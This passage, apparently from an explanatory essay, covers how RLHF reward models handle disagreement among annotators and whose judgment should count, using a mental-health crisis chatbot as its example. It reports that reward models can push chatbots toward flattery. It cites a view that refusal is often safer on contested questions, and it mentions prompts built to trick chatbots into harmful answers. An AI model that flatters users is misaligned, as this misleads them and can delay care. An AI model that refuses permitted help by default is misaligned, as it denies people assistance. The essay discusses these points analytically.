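Votes also don't show how much each person stands to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point and raises it for the other 20% by 10 points. The average benefit rises by 1.2 points, but 80% of users vote against the information, so the reward model learns to score answers higher without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons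 alone. Ratings could record the size of the benefit, but then a small group with extreme views could outweigh everyone else.

Annotators who understand the system can also exploit it. If the two directive clinicians falsely ranked the blended and exploratory replies fourth and fifth, the directive reply would win 62.5% of its comparisons, and no other reply would win more than 50%.

### What annotators disagree about

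Most disputes in ordinary preference data are less serious than this one. *Diverging Preferences* examines disputed pairs from MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and sorts the causes into ten categories. The table gives the share of disputed pairs with each cause, and a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
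| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the chatbot can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotation errors, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence more than 75% of them. But they inferred these causes by reading the pairs. If one answer is much longer than the other, two annotators may disagree because they prefer different lengths or because one of them stopped reading. The samples were also small. The researchers used 100 pairs from each dataset to draw up the categories and 50 more to check them.

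The clearest reason to hire an expert is the last row, where an annotator may have missed a mistake.

Standard reward models don't show when people are divided. One model in the study learned to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings. On new pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, it scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. The gap was still 1.34 on pairs where annotators had strong preferences for opposite answers, and 0.86 where most had called a tie.

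A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote should, in theory, give evenly divided pairs equal scores, so the researchers tested whether small score gaps could pick out the divided pairs. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen other pair, which would be 50% with guessing. The Bradley-Terry models got between 44% and 49%, even when they had trained on all the votes. The models have to score new answers from their text, and they apparently learn which features usually win without learning which ones divide people.

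Automatic tests have the same problem. A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and in 73% of the pairs where they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse, the judge usually favored the answer that complied. A model whose developer deliberately chose a cautious policy would therefore score lower.

### Softening the target

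The simplest remedy is to train on the share of annotators who preferred each answer instead of on the majority's choice. If *q* is the share who preferred B and *P* is the probability the reward model gives to B, the penalty is

$$-q\ln P-(1-q)\ln(1-P)$$

This penalty is smallest when *P* equals *q*, so the gap between the scores still reflects how the votes were split. With a majority label, the winner would count as the unanimous choice, and the penalty would keep falling as the gap grew.

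In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or vote shares as the target, and tested them on PPE-P, a collection of human preferences. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.295 with majority labels and 0.236 with vote shares. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the model trained on majority labels did worse than that baseline, and the one trained on vote shares did only slightly better.

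Training on vote shares instead of majority labels may reduce accuracy somewhat when there is a right answer. On RewardBench, the model trained on vote shares got 71.7% of pairs right, compared with 75.9% for majority labels. But with Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, vote shares did better, at 79.4% against 77.7%. Repeated training runs on MultiPref can differ by a few points, so neither result is conclusive. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of detecting sexism in Arabic comments, models trained on vote shares also matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones.

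Most datasets have only one vote per pair of answers. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to judge each pair ten times. They then required the reward model to give the chosen answer a larger lead when more of the ten votes agreed. The extra lead was 1 point for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for nine to one and zero for five to five. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on questions with several acceptable answers, but hardly changed on questions with one correct answer.

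That test had only 106 questions with several acceptable answers, and it estimated people's preferences by having three annotators guess how ten people would vote. Asking one language model ten times is also a poor substitute for asking ten people, because its answers may all reflect the same outlook.

Softer targets don't help the patient in crisis, because the scores in that example already came from vote shares and the blended reply still scored highest. Softening makes a reward model less overconfident, but the model still has a single ranking, and the chatbot still learns to produce the top-ranked reply.

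### Predicting the spread of opinion

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each answer, usually as an average and a standard deviation. Two answers might both average 6, one because everyone thinks it is mediocre and the other because half the annotators love it and half hate it. The best version in *Diverging Preferences* chose the preferred answer as often as an ordinary reward model did. It scored 61.5% at identifying divided pairs in MultiPref, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. That is an improvement, but it would still miss many of the disputes a developer would want to review.

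Comparisons alone can't determine the spread of opinions, because the predicted votes would be the same if every average and every standard deviation doubled. Fang and colleagues solve this by also labelling whether each answer passes a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84% of opinions place an answer above the low bar and 16% place it above the high one, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. With 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

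These extra labels raised the RewardBench accuracy of models trained on MultiPref to as much as 82.1%. However, the labels came from other AI models, including a strong existing reward model, so much of the gain may come from what those models had already learned. On PPE-P, the new models were slightly less accurate than the one trained on vote shares.

Developers can use the spread to make a reward model cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the cautious one 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

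Caution works well when one group's objection should count as a veto. But in the crisis example it would favor the blended reply even more, because the blend's lowest rating is 7, while the other two replies each have a 3.

### A separate reward model for each outlook

If the developer trains two reward models, one for each pair of clinicians, the first ranks the directive reply highest and the second ranks the exploratory reply highest, so the blended reply no longer wins. Together, the two models reproduce every vote in the example, and the developer can use each one to train a separate chatbot.

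Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do this without knowing who cast each vote. They train one reward model on the vote shares, the next on the errors that remain, and so on, adjusting each model's weight as they go. They aim for models with 30% of the total weight to prefer an answer if 30% of annotators prefer it. On four datasets, including MultiPref, two to four models together matched the vote shares better than the best possible single model.

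That comparison used a weak baseline. The single model had to give all its weight to one answer in each pair, so it was badly wrong whenever people were evenly divided. An ordinary reward model that predicted 50% for those pairs would have done much better. The stronger argument for several models is that each can be used to train a chatbot with a consistent approach.

The same votes can also come from many mixtures of people, so models found this way may not correspond to any real school of thought. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to describe their approach before they start labelling. A developer could then group the labels by stated approach, although people don't always judge the way they say they do.

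Someone still has to decide which chatbot answers the patient. Halpern and colleagues describe three options: show several answers, let the user choose an outlook, or pick one at random in proportion to its support. Random choice might suit story writing, but it would be a strange way to treat someone in crisis. A person in crisis may also be unable to compare approaches. For very contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

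Some institutions, such as crisis lines, know why people contact them and could decide in advance to give more weight to clinicians who share their approach. A general chatbot can't tell whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in danger. Jafari and colleagues propose that it detect this from the conversation and change its approach, but they say that how to do so is an open problem. They also suggest that the chatbot be more cautious, or pass the case to a person, on topics where experts disagree most.

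### Whose judgment should count?

Whether experts should have more say than the public depends on why the developer is asking anyone. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Steve Coyne separates three possible reasons. Annotators may be extending the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time to review. They may be providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide because they represent the people the chatbot will affect. The table applies these distinctions to four kinds of question.

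| Question | Annotators' role | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | People who judge as the developer would |
| Is this dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Experts |
| Is this word offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well |
| Should the chatbot take a side in a political dispute? | Authority | A representative sample of the public |

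Experts have a clear advantage only on questions of fact. On questions of value, if annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgment, a doctor is useful only if the developer wants the model to follow doctors' values. If they are meant to represent the public, a group made up only of doctors would not do that.

The role also determines whether it makes sense to screen annotators by agreement. On a political question, a developer that removed annotators for disagreeing would remove the views it set out to collect.

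Developers often mix these roles. OpenAI's researchers said that they trained InstructGPT on their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That makes sense for extension, but they also told annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suspects that such instructions explain some of the disagreement between annotators. A company might also drop the doctors who disagree with its staff, then advertise its chatbot as following doctors' judgment. The doctors would then appear to share responsibility for the company's decisions.

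Coyne recommends splitting up the questions and choosing annotators for each. For the patient in crisis, clinicians could provide evidence about whether directive replies prevent more deaths. How much independence to give up for a small reduction in risk is a different kind of question, which that evidence doesn't settle.

### The case for expert authority

Professions already settle some questions of this kind for the public. A licensed clinician has to follow standards on confidentiality and on when to override a patient's wishes, and those standards draw on experience of cases that went badly. It could be reasonable to require a chatbot that gives similar advice to meet them too. However, this argument supports the standards a profession has adopted, not the opinions of any three clinicians a vendor hires. It also doesn't help much when experts disagree over two approaches that the profession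 accepts.

Liability is a weaker argument for deferring to experts. Clinicians who harm their patients can lose their licences, which gives them a reason to be careful and patients somewhere to complain. But a clinician who labels answers isn't treating anyone and may never learn what the chatbot told a user. Coyne points out that responsibility stays most clearly with the company when annotators only extend its judgment. A company that defers to experts should therefore still be responsible for the result.

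The best argument for using expert raters is that a reply can harm people without their noticing. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study gave the example of a reply that tells someone they are doing fine and so delays their treatment for years. The user might rate that reply highly. Lay raters also often failed to notice when a reply endorsed one side of a quarrel. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that reward models help cause flattery in chatbots when they favor answers for agreeing with the user. Letting users choose by rating each reply would make the flattery worse.

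Experts can warn that reassurance delays treatment, and researchers can check whether it does. This is a reason to treat experts' judgments as evidence, but it doesn't follow that experts should decide how much risk an informed adult may accept.

### The case against

Patients often want different things from their doctors, and they are generally allowed to refuse treatment that a doctor thinks they need. Someone who has had a bad experience in hospital may have good reason to want a listener first. Strict rules also harm some people more than others. Jafari and colleagues note that a chatbot that quickly ends a conversation and refers the user to a professional may do most harm to people who can't afford one. Slow referral may do most harm to people in acute danger. Clinicians can estimate both harms, but they don't learn from their training whose harm matters more.

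The pool of experts can also be very narrow. All three psychiatrists in that study had trained in the United States, and the study included no patients, carers or peer support workers (people who use their own experience of mental illness to help others). Adding them would probably increase disagreement, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. But a developer that leaves them out is still choosing whose values to use, even if it calls the result an average.

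A sensible division is to let experts rule out replies they can show to be dangerous and let users or institutions choose among the rest. If a patient is upset but safe, both pairs of clinicians might accept either main reply, and then the patient's preference should decide. The choice is harder when each school thinks the other's reply could lead to a patient's death and nobody has the data to show who is right. The company or institution running the chatbot then has to pick an approach, and it should tell users which one it picked and who advised it.
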